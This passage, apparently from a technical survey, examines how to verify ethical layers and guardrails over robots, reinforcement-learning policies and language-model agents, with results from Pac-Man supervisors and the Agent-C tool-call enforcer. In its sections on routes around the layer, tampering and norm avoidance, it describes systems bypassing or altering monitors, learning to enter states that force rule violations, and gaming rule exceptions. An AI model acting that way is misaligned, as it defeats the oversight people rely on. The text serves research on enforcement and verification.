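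Leahy and colleagues point out that existing monitors and detectors for unfamiliar inputs are not designed to detect when a machine's model no longer represents the machine or its surroundings. They want methods that distinguish a machine outside its permitted operating conditions from one whose model describes those conditions wrongly. For example, an aircraft approved only for daylight has left its permitted conditions if it flies at dusk. If it flies in daylight but its detector misses far more people than the model predicts, the model is wrong, and staying in daylight will not fix it.

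A monitor also can't determine how the system should respond to what it detects. In Leahy and colleagues' example, a monitor detects that a vehicle's brakes have weakened. The vehicle could then brake earlier, drive only in less hazardous conditions or stop altogether, and somebody has to specify and verify which it should do. For an ethical layer, the response is a fallback action and needs the same proof as any other action, even though the alarm means the layer's information about the current state may be wrong.

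## What can be guaranteed when the underlying system is opaque

An opaque underlying system might be a learned controller, or a planner whose supplier keeps the code secret. The verifier knows only the system's interface, meaning the proposals and commands it sends and the orders it accepts. That is enough to prove the selection claim, and for the layer to block forbidden commands as long as every command passes through it. It is not enough to show that the system will propose a good option, carry out an order as given or do so in time.

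### Guarantees that need only the interface

A proof of the selection claim holds regardless of what produced the options. Engineers could therefore replace Ethan's planner with a neural network and keep the proof, provided the network's output had the same format. Dennis and Fisher describe the planner only as a source of annotated plans.

The theory of blocking comes from computer security. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied monitors that observe a program step by step and stop it when the next step would break a rule. Schneider proved that such a monitor, which has no information about what the program will do later, can enforce only safety properties. These are rules whose every violation shows up after a finite number of steps, such as "never send a message after reading a file." A monitor can't enforce "a customer who pays will eventually get the service,"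 because however long the customer has waited, the service might still arrive. It can prevent the seller from doing anything else after taking the money, but the seller may then do nothing at all.

A monitor can enforce rules on a program only if it can stop the program, receives every relevant step and is safe from the program's interference. These conditions do not depend on how the program works inside, so the method suits an opaque system. The guarantee covers the program's commands, not their effects. A layer can reliably block a command to drive faster than 1 metre per second, but it can block a command that would frighten the patient only if an annotation correctly predicts that effect.

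Some events are beyond any monitor's control. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012) compare two rules with the same time limit. One forbids logging in for three time units after a failure, and a monitor can enforce it by refusing logins. The other requires a delivery within three time units of a request. A monitor that can only block actions cannot enforce this rule, because it can neither make the delivery nor stop the clock. Similarly, a layer that can only block a care robot's actions can guarantee that the robot will wait 30 minutes before repeating a request a patient has refused, but not that it will call a nurse within 5 minutes of a fall.

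The layer could guarantee at least an attempt to call if it could place the call itself. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) sorts actions by whether a monitor can block them, add them, both or neither.

| Can the layer block it? | Can the layer add it? | Example for a care robot |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Speaking, if the layer controls the loudspeaker |
| Yes | No | Opening a patient's file, if only the underlying system has the password |
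| No | Yes | Sounding an alarm that the underlying system can also sound directly |
| No | No | A patient falling, or time passing |

The layer can enforce a prohibition only if it can block the forbidden action, and a duty only if it can add the required one. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024), a paper on European data protection law, points out that the system's interface determines which actions the layer can block or add. The paper uses WhyEnf, a tool that checks whether a rule belongs to a class it can enforce. Engineers could run a similar check on ethical rules while they can still change the design, for instance by giving the layer its own telephone line.

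Some rules can be checked only by comparing runs, such as the rule that what a robot tells visitors must not depend on the patient's diagnosis. *Runtime Enforcement of Security Policies on Black Box Reactive Programs* (Ngo, Massacci and colleagues, 2015) shows how to enforce some rules of this kind without inspecting the program, by running extra copies on different inputs. One copy might receive no diagnosis, and visitors would hear only that copy's answers. The method assumes that the program always gives the same answers to the same sequence of inputs. This assumption fails for a learned system that chooses its answers at random.

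### How SLEEC@run.time hands obligations to the robot

The layer that De Sanctis and colleagues built for a rehabilitation robot, SLEEC@run.time, can sit over any kind of system, including one that learns. Its designers divide the system's possible states into three regions:

- Ethics-respectful: no rule's condition is true, so the rules require nothing. This assumes that the set of rules is complete.
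- Ethics-critical: at least one rule's condition is true. The robot's behaviour may be unacceptable, but some sequence of corrective actions would return it to an ethics-respectful state.
- Ethics-disregarding: the behaviour is unacceptable and there is no way back. This happens if the robot has no rules, if the rules leave something out, or if the robot does not fulfil an obligation.

A system is "ethically enforceable" if, after any change of state, there is a set of obligations that would return it to the ethics-respectful region if fulfilled. Like the availability claim, this guarantees that a remedy exists, but not that the robot will carry it out. The definition also doesn't limit how long the system may stay in the critical region.

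The regions do not quite match the rules. One rule applies when a patient is not ready for a meal. If the patient is in REM sleep, the robot must let them sleep and inform a nurse. After the robot does this, the patient is still asleep and the rule's condition is still true, so the state is still critical under the definition, even though the robot has done everything the rule requires. A verifier would do better to check whether the robot fulfils each obligation on time.

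The layer runs a standard control loop called MAPE-K (monitor, analyse, plan and execute, with shared knowledge). If a patient is in pain after exercising, it works like this:

1. The monitor reads the robot's sensor data and turns it into a condition, "the user has physical issues".
2. The enforcer applies the rules, which engineers have written as an executable mathematical model. It returns an obligation to tell the patient that the session is suspended and to alert a nurse.
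3. The executor translates the obligation into tasks that the robot can perform and sends them to the robot.
4. The robot's behaviour manager, which normally plans and dispatches its tasks, drops what it had planned and starts the new tasks.

The behaviour manager belongs to the underlying system. If it is opaque, nobody can prove that it will give the new tasks priority.

SLEEC@run.time responds to conditions by sending the robot extra tasks, rather than by intercepting commands as Arkin's governor does. The robot's ordinary tasks go from the behaviour manager to the hardware without passing through the layer. By design, then, the system does not satisfy the part of the execution claim that requires every action to pass through the layer.

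### What the 750 tests covered

De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 test cases with random values for the conditions in the rules and recorded which obligations the rules required in each. The layer returned the expected obligation in all 750.

The test program used only the onboard computer of a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot. It supplied invented conditions instead of sensing real ones, and it logged the resulting tasks without carrying them out. The tests therefore support the selection claim but not the other three. They could not have revealed a camera that fails to detect pain or a call to the nurse that never connects, and they did not check whether the robot would always have a compliant action available. De Sanctis and colleagues conclude that the layer always brought the system back to the ethics-respectful region, but they measured only whether it worked out the right obligation.

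Even for selection, this is testing and not proof. Suppose a programming error has an effect only for one combination of ten yes-or-no conditions. If each test sets the conditions independently and at random, 750 tests have about a 48 per cent chance of missing the error. Model checking would find it because it covers every combination.

The layer took 76.1 milliseconds on average, and at most 104, from the simulated condition to the robot's receipt of the obligation. Evaluating the rules took only 1.68 milliseconds of that. To test how evaluation time grows, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 110 artificial sets of 10 to 60 rules, with 2 to 20 clauses per rule. The time rose roughly with the square of the total number of clauses (the exponent was 2.07). This growth does not matter yet for the rule sets people have written, which are small. The largest published example the study considered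 has 39 rules for a car, and artificial sets of that size took about 15 milliseconds to evaluate.

They also demonstrated the layer on a real humanoid robot, ARI, using only the exercise rule. ARI displayed the next exercise or asked the patient how to continue, as the conditions required. This shows that a real robot can carry out such obligations. The exercise rule includes a one-minute rest, but the prototype did not implement time limits, so the demonstration provides no evidence about deadlines.

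### Routes around the layer

A layer can block only the commands that reach it. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them "buried deep within the bowels of the target", and that a rule against sending has to cover them all. Similarly, a robot might move because its planner sends a command, because an obstacle-avoidance reflex acts directly on the motors, or because somebody operates it by remote control.

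The software that connects a robot's components can also let other programs bypass the ethical layer. The layer triggers ARI's behaviours by sending a message on a named channel. Unless engineers restrict access, any other program that can publish on that channel can trigger them too. Fisher, Collins and colleagues point out in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* that engineers usually just assume this connecting software is correct.

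An opaque system can achieve a forbidden result through permitted commands. If a rule blocks the command "share medical data", a robot might still display a patient's file on its screen while a visitor is in the room. To rule this out, engineers would have to identify every combination of permitted actions that amounts to sharing.

The check is most reliable when placed at the last point before the hardware, with no other connection between the underlying system and the motors, screen or network. A verifier can then inspect the wiring and access rights without understanding the underlying system.

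### Delay

By the time the robot acts on a decision, the situation may have changed. Suppose a robot moving at speed *v* must stay at least 1 metre from a person who is standing still. If *τ* is the delay between sensing the person and starting to brake, and *b* is the rate of braking, the robot must detect the person at a distance of at least:

1 + *vτ* + *v*²/2*b* metres

At 1 metre per second, with braking of 1 metre per second squared, a delay of 0.1 seconds requires a distance of 1.6 metres. A delay of one second, roughly how often the layers on the Nao robots updated their decisions, requires 2.5 metres.

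The calculation must use the longest possible delay, not the average. SLEEC@run.time's figure of 104 milliseconds is only the longest delay in 750 tests, and it leaves out the time that real sensors and motors take. The layer also ran on a separate workstation connected to the robot by WiFi, so a lost connection could delay an order indefinitely.

Engineers can deal with lost messages by making the layer's permission expire. If the robot receives no fresh permission within, say, 200 milliseconds, a simple onboard circuit starts the fallback action. Farrell and colleagues describe a drone for inspecting underground mines that needs such a fallback. If it loses its signal, it must retrace its path and land by itself.

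Expiring permissions still cannot guarantee that the robot performs a duty by a deadline. Schneider notes that a monitor could enforce a limit on the number of steps a program takes by stopping the program when it reaches the limit. A layer could therefore guarantee that a robot takes no more than ten further actions before calling a nurse. But the robot could stay within that limit by stopping without making the call, which would leave the patient on the floor.

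### Interrupting a task

A robot cannot always switch tasks immediately. De Sanctis and colleagues require it to be in a quiescent state first, one stable enough for it to change its behaviour safely. A robot carrying a tray of hot food may have to put the tray down before it goes to a patient who has fallen. The average of 76.1 milliseconds does not include the time this takes.

To prove that the robot meets a deadline, a verifier needs an upper limit on the wait from every state the robot can reach. If the deadline is 5 minutes and the longest uninterruptible task takes 4, only 1 minute remains for everything else. An opaque system has no such limit. Engineers can supply one by building a separate, verified routine that takes control and brings the robot to a stable state, but that routine must work from any position the underlying system might leave the robot in.

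The robot might also carry out only part of an order, telling the patient that the session is suspended but failing to alert the nurse. An opaque planner might also resume the exercises immediately afterwards. The layer therefore has to keep the order in force and confirm the result independently of the underlying system, for example by waiting for the nurse to acknowledge the alert. If no acknowledgement arrives, the layer can try another way to alert the nurse while there is still time.

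### Tampering with the layer

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed that changing one line of code can reverse an ethical layer's purpose. One Nao robot stood in for a human who had to choose between two buttons, and a second Nao had information about which was correct. The second robot could take no action, go to either button, or point to either one. Its layer predicted where both robots would end up after each action and scored each robot higher the farther it would be from the wrong button. They changed only the line that combined the two scores.

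| Score used for each action | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|
| The human's score | Points out the correct button if the human is heading for the wrong one |
| The robot's own score | Goes to the correct button itself and ignores the human |
| Minus the human's score | Points to the wrong button if the human is heading for the correct one |

All three versions choose the action with the best score, so a proof of this property would hold for each. A proof that the layer never directs the human to the wrong button would fail for the third version, but only if somebody reran it on the altered program. A verifier therefore needs evidence that the program on the robot is the one that passed verification, such as a digital signature that the robot checks whenever it starts.

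Vanderelst and Winfield consider a stronger measure, in which a robot must authenticate its rules with a secure server and is disabled if the check fails. They doubt that this would deter determined hackers or unethical designers, and argue that preventing misuse requires regulation and law. A signature proves only who approved the rules, and an unscrupulous manufacturer can sign bad ones. Disabling the robot is also a fallback action that may break a duty, such as helping a patient whose blood sugar is falling dangerously low.

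The underlying system might also alter the layer, through a fault or because training has rewarded it for getting its actions approved. Schneider's remedy is isolation, meaning the monitored program cannot write to the monitor's rules or memory. Running the layer on a separate computer, as SLEEC@run.time does, makes this easier. But SLEEC@run.time also lets people upload new rules while the robot is working, so a verifier has to check that neither an intruder nor the underlying system can upload them.

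### Keeping the assurance after a change

A proof applies to particular rules, contexts and components, and any of these may change after deployment. If designers can foresee a change of context, they can include it in the proof. In their 2021 paper on Juno, the smart-home agent, Dennis and colleagues gave each context a condition, such as "night", and a list of changes to the ethical values. At night, being able to see loses its value and being awake becomes slightly bad. In each cycle the agent restores its default values so that changes from an earlier context don't persist, applies the changes for every context that currently holds, and then judges its options.

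Several contexts can hold at once, so Dennis and colleagues require designers to ensure that no two of them assign different values to the same thing. A fire, for example, removes the small penalty for leaving the house. If a "winter" context increased that penalty, the penalty in a winter fire would depend on which change the agent applied last.

They then used model checking to cover every possible sequence of contexts. The property they proved for a fire was:

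□ (B fire ⇒ ◊ D evacuate)

D means that the agent has attempted the action. The formula requires that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually attempts an evacuation. It sets no deadline and doesn't require the attempt to succeed, so a house that waited an hour would satisfy it, and so would one whose alarm made no sound. The proof also covers only the contexts and values in the program. If residents edit them, someone has to run the check again, and any counterexample will give the residents a situation in which their new values cause a violation.

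SLEEC@run.time lets experts revise the rules. Engineers then translate and analyse the new version, which replaces the old one without changes to the rest of the layer. De Sanctis and colleagues loaded each set of rules before a test began and report no test in which the rules changed during a task. If a robot has 5 minutes to wake a patient before it must alert a nurse, and new rules arrive after 3 minutes, the verifier needs to know whether the original deadline still applies.

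Fisher, Collins and colleagues proposed "self-certifying" systems in 2018 to handle changes to components. Such a system checks whether it is still within the limits under which a regulator approved it. It uses a safety model, which records those limits, and a self model, which describes what each component should do. Two further models cover its tasks and its interaction with people. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second reports only 10 times, the system can classify the sensor as faulty and rely on others. The system detects when it has left its limits, or is about to, and acts to keep the problem from getting worse, but it does not approve itself again after a change.

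In an example from Fisher, Collins and colleagues, an unmanned aircraft must report its status to its operator every second. According to its self model, the antenna works if and only if the aircraft can both send and receive. When the antenna is damaged, a monitor infers that the aircraft cannot send and has therefore broken the reporting rule. This does not follow, because the aircraft may have lost only its ability to receive, as they also mention, and could then continue reporting. A mistake of this kind in a self model could cause an unnecessary emergency landing, so the models need verification too.

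Their paper describes an architecture, not a working system. Engineers have since built parts of what these proposals call for. SLEEC@run.time can replace its rules while running. Farrell and colleagues describe a debris-grasping arm whose monitors detected deliberately introduced faults on physical hardware.

Automatic re-verification is still a proposal in the more recent papers. Dennis and Fisher suggested in 2024 that a system which learns its users' values could recheck itself against standard scenarios after each change and flag preferences that conflict with ordinary ethics. In the same year, Leahy and colleagues discussed safety arguments updated during use, and systems that run new simulations or tests on themselves. They point out that someone would then have to verify the component that does the re-verifying.

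If further learning changes an opaque system, the proof of how the ethical layer selects options still holds, and the layer can still block commands, as long as the system's interface and the routes to the hardware stay the same. Engineers have to measure again how often the system offers a compliant option and how quickly it carries out an order, because the earlier measurements describe the old version.

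## Placing the layer over a policy learned by reinforcement

Reinforcement learning often produces an opaque system, but an ethical layer can easily use the scores it gives to actions. The trained system has a score for each action it could take, called a Q-value, which estimates the total reward that will follow. Its policy is to take the action with the highest score. An ethical layer can remove the forbidden actions and let the policy choose the highest-scoring action that remains. The layer starts with every action the machine can take, so it won't miss a compliant one because a planner failed to propose it. A dead end or a fault in the rules may still leave no compliant action.

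Engineers can add the layer to a finished policy, or use it during training so that the policy learns from the layer's verdicts. Adding it afterwards keeps the rules separate, and a new rule takes effect without retraining. But the policy will have learned to score actions without the layer. If a self-driving car's route uses a private road that it may not enter, a layer added afterwards would stop the car at the entrance and make it turn back, whereas a car trained under the rule could have taken another road from the start. If the street leading to the entrance is one-way, the car cannot legally go on or turn round.

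### The normative supervisor

In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues built such a layer for an agent that plays Pac-Man. Hatschka and colleagues later built their Pac-Man filter as a version of it with a different reasoner. In the game, Pac-Man eats food pellets in a maze while two ghosts wander at random. Touching a ghost normally loses the game, but after Pac-Man eats a "power pellet" the ghosts are scared, and it can eat them for 200 points each. The ethical rule forbids eating ghosts, so it conflicts directly with the reward. At each move, the supervisor works as follows:

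1. The agent sends it the current state (where Pac-Man and the ghosts are, and whether the ghosts are scared) and the possible actions, which are to stop or to move in any open direction.
2. A translator turns the state and the norms into a defeasible deontic theory. This contains facts, rules about what counts as what, rules about duties and prohibitions, and an order that settles conflicts between rules. "Defeasible" means that a rule holds unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats it.
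3. A theorem prover derives which actions the rules forbid. If a scared ghost could reach the cell north of Pac-Man, for example, moving north counts as eating a ghost, so the rules forbid moving north.
4. The supervisor deletes the forbidden actions, and the policy takes the remaining action with the highest Q-value.

If Th(*s*) is the theory for state *s*, the last two steps are:

permitted(*s*) = {*a* : Th(*s*) does not prove that *a* is forbidden}

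chosen action = the *a* in permitted(*s*) with the highest *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Neufeld and colleagues prove by hand that this procedure returns either only compliant actions or an empty set. Their proof establishes the first half of the selection claim for the procedure, but not for the program that implements it.

The proof also depends on how engineers encode the norms. In *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, Neufeld (2024) found that the supervisor could not handle some duties that an agent can fulfil in more than one way. Suppose a merchant under attack must negotiate and can do so by handing over goods or singing. The original encoding would make both actions obligatory, and because the agent can do only one thing at a time, each duty would forbid the other. Neufeld's revised definition counts a violation when something is obligatory and the prover cannot show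 that it holds, so either action complies.

### When the rules forbid every action

If no permitted action remains, the supervisor looks for the lesser evil. It takes each action in turn, adds the assumption that this action is obligatory, and reads from the prover's log how many rules then apply and how many are defeated:

score = rules applied − rules defeated

The policy chooses among the actions with the highest score. The score gives every rule the same weight, unlike an ethical policy that ranks violations by seriousness. Other things being equal, an action that breaks one grave rule scores higher than an action that breaks two trivial ones, and a duty written as two rules counts twice.

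The method can respect a contrary-to-duty obligation. In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) added the rule that if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, it must do so while standing still. When they replayed one recorded state in which every action was forbidden, the supervisor now recommended only stopping.

### Results in the game

The 2021 tests used batches of 100 games. A policy trained to eat ghosts ate 1.7 per game on its own and none under the supervisor. The policies in the 2022 paper were trained for longer, and each played 1,000 test games.

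| Policy | Supervisor | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned to eat scared ghosts | No | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Learned to eat scared ghosts | Yes | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.043 |
| Learned to avoid all ghosts | No | 90.5% | 1,208 | 0.067 |
| Learned to avoid all ghosts | Yes | 91.4% | 1,217 | 0.020 |

The supervisor removed about 98 per cent of the violations by the ghost-eating policy. Under supervision, that policy scored about 400 fewer points per game, mostly because it missed the bonus for eating ghosts, but it won as often as before. It still ate 43 ghosts in 1,000 games, so the earlier run of 100 games without violations had established little.

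According to the supervisor's logs, nearly all the violations happened in states with no permitted action. Neufeld and colleagues give a proof that there are only two such situations: scared ghosts on both sides of Pac-Man in a corner or passage, and one scared ghost at the only exit from a dead-end passage. The proof relies on the claim that two ghosts cannot block three exits. But the supervisor also forbids moving into any cell that a scared ghost could reach next, and a ghost diagonal to Pac-Man may be able to reach two of the exits. The proof therefore works only in a maze with no open two-by-two blocks of cells, a condition missing from the proof.

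The game reports every position exactly and carries out every move, so these tests say little about the information and execution claims.

### Filtering a policy that never met the filter

The 2022 paper also reports a test of a stricter set of rules, which kept Pac-Man away from the power pellets so that the ghosts would never become scared. Under these rules Pac-Man ate no ghosts, but it won only 13.9 per cent of its games, even though it doesn't need the pellets to win.

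Neufeld and colleagues give two reasons. Each forbidden cell acted as a wall, which created four more places where ghosts could trap Pac-Man, and the supervisor blocked the escape route even when this meant losing the game. The policy also kept giving its highest score to moves that the supervisor then deleted. Its second choice was sometimes to stop, so Pac-Man stood still until the ghosts' movements changed the scores or a ghost reached it.

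Any policy trained without the layer can perform badly once the layer is added. A Q-value estimates the reward that follows an action if the agent acts freely from then on. If the layer will block the next step, the estimate is wrong, and the agent ends up in states that it rarely visited in training and handles badly. For example, a delivery robot might obey every rule but never make its delivery because it waits indefinitely outside a closed corridor.

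A policy that keeps learning under the filter may also learn to exploit it. In another test, the rules let Pac-Man eat any ghost once it had been forced to eat one. Over 1,000 games, it broke the rule 55 times and ate 97 ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that the extra reward taught the agent to enter states where it could not avoid eating a ghost. The increase from about 43 violations to 55 could be chance. Either way, a designer can prevent this kind of learning by withholding any reward that comes from a violation.

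### Turning verdicts into penalties

In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) used the supervisor during training. There it blocks nothing. Whenever the agent tries an action, the prover checks whether the rules forbid it, and a second reward function records the answer:

*R*ₙ(*s*, *a*) = −1 if Th(*s*) proves that *a* is forbidden, and 0 otherwise

The agent learns two Q-values for each action, one for the task (*Q*ₜ) and one for future penalties (*Q*ₙ). Multi-objective reinforcement learning offers several ways to combine them, and Neufeld tried two:

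- Weighted sum: take the action with the highest *Q*ₜ + *wQ*ₙ, where *w* is a positive weight.
- Strict priority: keep only the actions with the highest *Q*ₙ, then take the one with the highest *Q*ₜ.

Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies comply best. Doubling the penalty doubles every policy's expected total penalty, so their order stays the same. In the weighted sum, however, *w* must be large enough for compliance to outweigh the task.

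The main test used 9,000 training games and 1,000 test games on a five-by-three grid with one ghost. Both ways of combining the Q-values produced the same policy.

| Training | Supervisor as filter | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Task and penalties | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Task only | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
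| Task and penalties | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The filter alone stopped the violations but ruined the agent's play. Using only penalties preserved the play but left a sixth of the violations. Combining the two worked best because the policy trained with penalties seldom chose actions the filter had to block.

In the full-sized maze, the agent ate 34 ghosts in 1,000 games with penalties alone, 43 with the filter alone and 21 with both. The gap between 34 and 43 could be due to chance, but the gap between 43 and 21 probably isn't. Neufeld's explanation is that training teaches the agent to avoid places where it could get trapped, whereas the filter acts only once the agent is in one.

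### Why penalties produce a tendency

Neufeld proves that the best policy under either method is ethical, provided an ethical policy exists. But a real agent learns from a limited number of games and only approximates the best policy. In the small grid, the agent trained with penalties ate 142 ghosts in 1,000 games. Adding the filter cut this to one, so almost all of those violations were avoidable.

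How the agent represents its surroundings also affects what it can learn. In the large maze, it counted nearby ghosts without recording their colour. When Neufeld changed the rules to permit eating blue ghosts but not orange ones, the agent trained with penalties kept avoiding both. An agent trained only on the task, with the filter on top, ate 831 blue ghosts and no orange ones in 1,000 games. When Neufeld gave the penalty-trained agent separate information about each colour, it learned the distinction but still ate 20 orange ghosts. Strict priority also failed in this maze, because Pac-Man stayed at its starting point, where it could not break the rule.

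Training with penalties also has a different aim from the selection claim. It reduces the expected total of violations over time, with later ones counting for less, and this can mean breaking a rule that the agent could have kept. Neufeld showed this in 2024 with a simulated merchant who must stay out of areas where bandits attack. On one map, avoiding one of these areas meant crossing two others later, and the trained merchant entered the first area instead. A filter that checks one action at a time would have kept the merchant out of it and caused two violations instead of one. If "compliant" means that the agent can also keep complying afterwards, neither route is compliant, and the merchant chose the less bad one. A verifier must decide which definition applies before judging the result.

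The same paper fixed a fault in the 2022 method, which gave every forbidden action the same penalty. When the merchant could not avoid an attack, the rules required negotiation, but fighting carried no greater penalty and earned a higher reward, so the merchant fought. Neufeld made the agent count how many rules each action breaks and use the count to choose between actions with equal expected penalties, and the merchant then negotiated.

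Neufeld also replaced the live theorem prover with a precomputed table that lists the number of violations for each action under each combination of relevant facts. Building the table took about half a second, and training time fell by more than 99 per cent. Such a table could also help a verifier, since a program can check every entry if the relevant facts are few.

Later work extends both arrangements. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, by Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), uses penalties to enforce duties that unfold over time. *Normative Narrator*, by Neufeld and van Berkel (2026), describes a supervisor that can filter actions, add penalties or do both. The supervisor also explains why it allowed one action and not the others, as demonstrated with a simulated taxi driver.

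### A pipeline that extracts exceptions from data

All these systems need people to write the norms and their exceptions. The thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) automates part of that work. It gives a reward-seeking agent a supervisor made up of advisers that represent different stakeholders. A symbolic reasoning engine weighs the advisers' arguments about whether a norm applies in the current context, and the agent learns from the resulting judgements. A separate algorithm extracts from data the reasons that suspend a norm or reinstate it.

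Alcaraz built these components and tested them empirically, the agent in versions of a simulated taxi task and the extraction algorithm on several datasets. Formal guarantees remain future work. Extraction gives the verifier more to check, because a wrongly extracted exception makes a forbidden action count as compliant. A proof that the agent follows the extracted exceptions has little value until someone has approved those exceptions.

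The thesis also defines "norm avoidance", in which an agent games the norms instead of following them, and proposes a remedy. Suppose a care robot's duty to help somebody dress lapses if the curtains are open. A robot rewarded for saving time might learn to open the curtains whenever somebody asks for help. It breaks no rule, so a correct ethical layer would permit every step. To catch this, a verifier can list the exceptions that the agent can trigger itself.

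### Formal Raising

Drechsler and Plump propose including formal rules in a model's development from the beginning. They build on "model raising", the idea that a language model should acquire values along with its abilities instead of receiving them at the end of training. Their proposal, Formal Raising, would add ethical properties that a machine can check.

What they built is the small program that compares actions by the priority of the rules they break. They demonstrated it on worked examples, such as disclosing private information to prevent serious harm, and trained no model. The rest is a proposal for using the program's verdicts in four ways:

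- labelling training examples as good or bad
- adding the rules to the objective that training optimises
- ranking or removing candidate actions before the model carries them out
- turning conflicts and ties into harder lessons

They also suggest that a language model could draft formal rules from policy documents, for experts to approve.

Of the four uses, only removing actions before execution can guarantee anything about what the machine does. A component that does this is an ethical layer, although Drechsler and Plump want formal properties to shape development and not become "another post-hoc governor". The other three uses have the same limit as Neufeld's penalties, because proving that a training label is correct does not show what the model learns from it. Drechsler and Plump accept that verifying the internals of an arbitrary language model is unrealistic with current techniques,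 and that strict rules may stop being strict once they are part of a training objective.

### What a verifier can sign off

A verifier could also examine the trained policy directly. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) present one algorithm that model-checks whether an agent has the right obligations and another that modifies a policy until it meets those obligations. They illustrate both on small grid worlds and on simplified models of neural policies. For a neural policy, the proof covers only the simplified model, so someone must also show that the model matches the policy.

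| Arrangement | What a verifier can sign off | What a verifier still has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Layer over a finished policy | The layer passes only permitted actions whenever there are any, whatever the policy has learned | How often no action is permitted, and how well the machine does its task under the layer |
| Penalties in training, no layer afterwards | The penalties match the rules | How often the trained policy breaks a rule |
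| Penalties in training and a layer afterwards | The same as for a layer over a finished policy | The same two quantities (in the small grid, adding penalties greatly improved play under the layer) |
| Model checking of the trained policy | A model of the policy meets its obligations | How closely the model matches the policy |
| Formal Raising, as proposed | The verdicts used in training follow from the rules and the descriptions of the actions | What the trained model does |

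All five depend on accurate information about the state and on correctly encoded rules, but they differ in how they handle rule changes. Engineers can update a layer immediately, but a policy trained with penalties keeps avoiding what the old rules forbade until engineers retrain it. If a machine uses both, a new rule can therefore recreate the problem of a filter placed over a policy that was trained without it, and the verifier has to repeat the measurements.

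## Placing the layer over a language-model agent

A policy trained by reinforcement gives the ethical layer a score for each action on a fixed list, but a language-model agent has no such list. Its language model reads a request, plans, and acts by calling tools, which are functions such as "cancel this order" or "run this program". The model writes each call as text and chooses the arguments itself. Developers now often put a separate component, usually called a guardrail, between the model and the tools to enforce a written policy, such as a shop's rules on refunds. A guardrail does the job of an ethical layer, and the same four claims apply to it.

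### How software agents differ from robots

An agent that handles refunds can nearly always refuse, unlike an aircraft low on fuel, which has to land somewhere. If the rules only forbid things, refusing complies with them, so the availability claim is easy to satisfy. Duties to act remain a problem, as they are for robots. If the shop's policy requires the agent to pass every report of a dangerous product to a member of staff, a layer that can only block actions cannot make the agent do so.

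The rules are also mostly about meaning, such as whether a message discloses a customer's private details, so text has to be translated into a checkable form at two points. Before deployment, someone translates the written policy into formal rules. Then, at every decision, some component has to determine whether the conditions in those rules are true. People have time to review the formal rules, but the conditions are evaluated while the agent is working, often by another language model.

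Finally, the set of possible actions is open-ended. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that formal enforcement typically relies on a well-defined vocabulary of actions, whereas agents turn a user's intent directly into low-level tool calls. An agent whose only tool runs Python can use it to delete files, send messages or download software, so a list of permitted tools does little to limit what the agent can do.

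### Agent-C and the order of tool calls

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C, which enforces rules about the order of tool calls and the data behind them. For example, before an online shop's agent looks up an order, it must have found the customer by email address, and the order must belong to that customer. Each step works as follows:

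1. The language model proposes a tool call.
2. Agent-C fetches any data that the rules mention, such as the owner of the order.
3. It adds the proposed call to the trace, which is the record of every call so far and its result.
4. A solver, which is a program that searches for a way to make a set of formulas true, checks whether any complete trace that begins this way would satisfy all the rules.
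5. If one would, the call goes ahead. Otherwise the model tries again, and after a set number of failures Agent-C substitutes a harmless call that only records an error.

Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C lets through keeps the trace compliant in this sense. The proof is short because the procedure can return one of the model's calls only after the solver has approved it. The proof requires no assumptions about the language model. It establishes the first half of the selection claim for the algorithm, taking the formal rules as given. The second half does not apply because Agent-C does not rank violations.

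The solver's test is limited because the solver approves an action if at least one possible future satisfies the rules. Suppose one rule requires a refund after the agent opens a refund case, and another forbids the refund until the bank has confirmed the payment. The solver approves opening the case because the bank might confirm. If the bank refuses, the agent cannot satisfy both rules. Alur and colleagues distinguished this "collaborative possibility" from a strategy that works whatever others do.

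If the model tries to end a session before fulfilling a duty, Agent-C ends the session with an error status. The theorem about whole sessions covers only sessions that end without this error. Agent-C therefore detects an unfulfilled duty but does not make the agent perform it.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, with a language model playing the customer. In this table, "compliant" is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rules, and "completed" is the share it finished without breaking any.

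| Model and setting | Compliant, without Agent-C | Compliant, with Agent-C | Completed, without Agent-C | Completed, with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
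| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 100% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

The 100 per cent scores follow from the theorem if the program implements the algorithm correctly, so they further support the selection claim. The completion figures are more informative. They rose in every row, which suggests that making the model try again often led it to an acceptable way of doing the task. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 still failed more than half of the airline tasks while breaking no rules.

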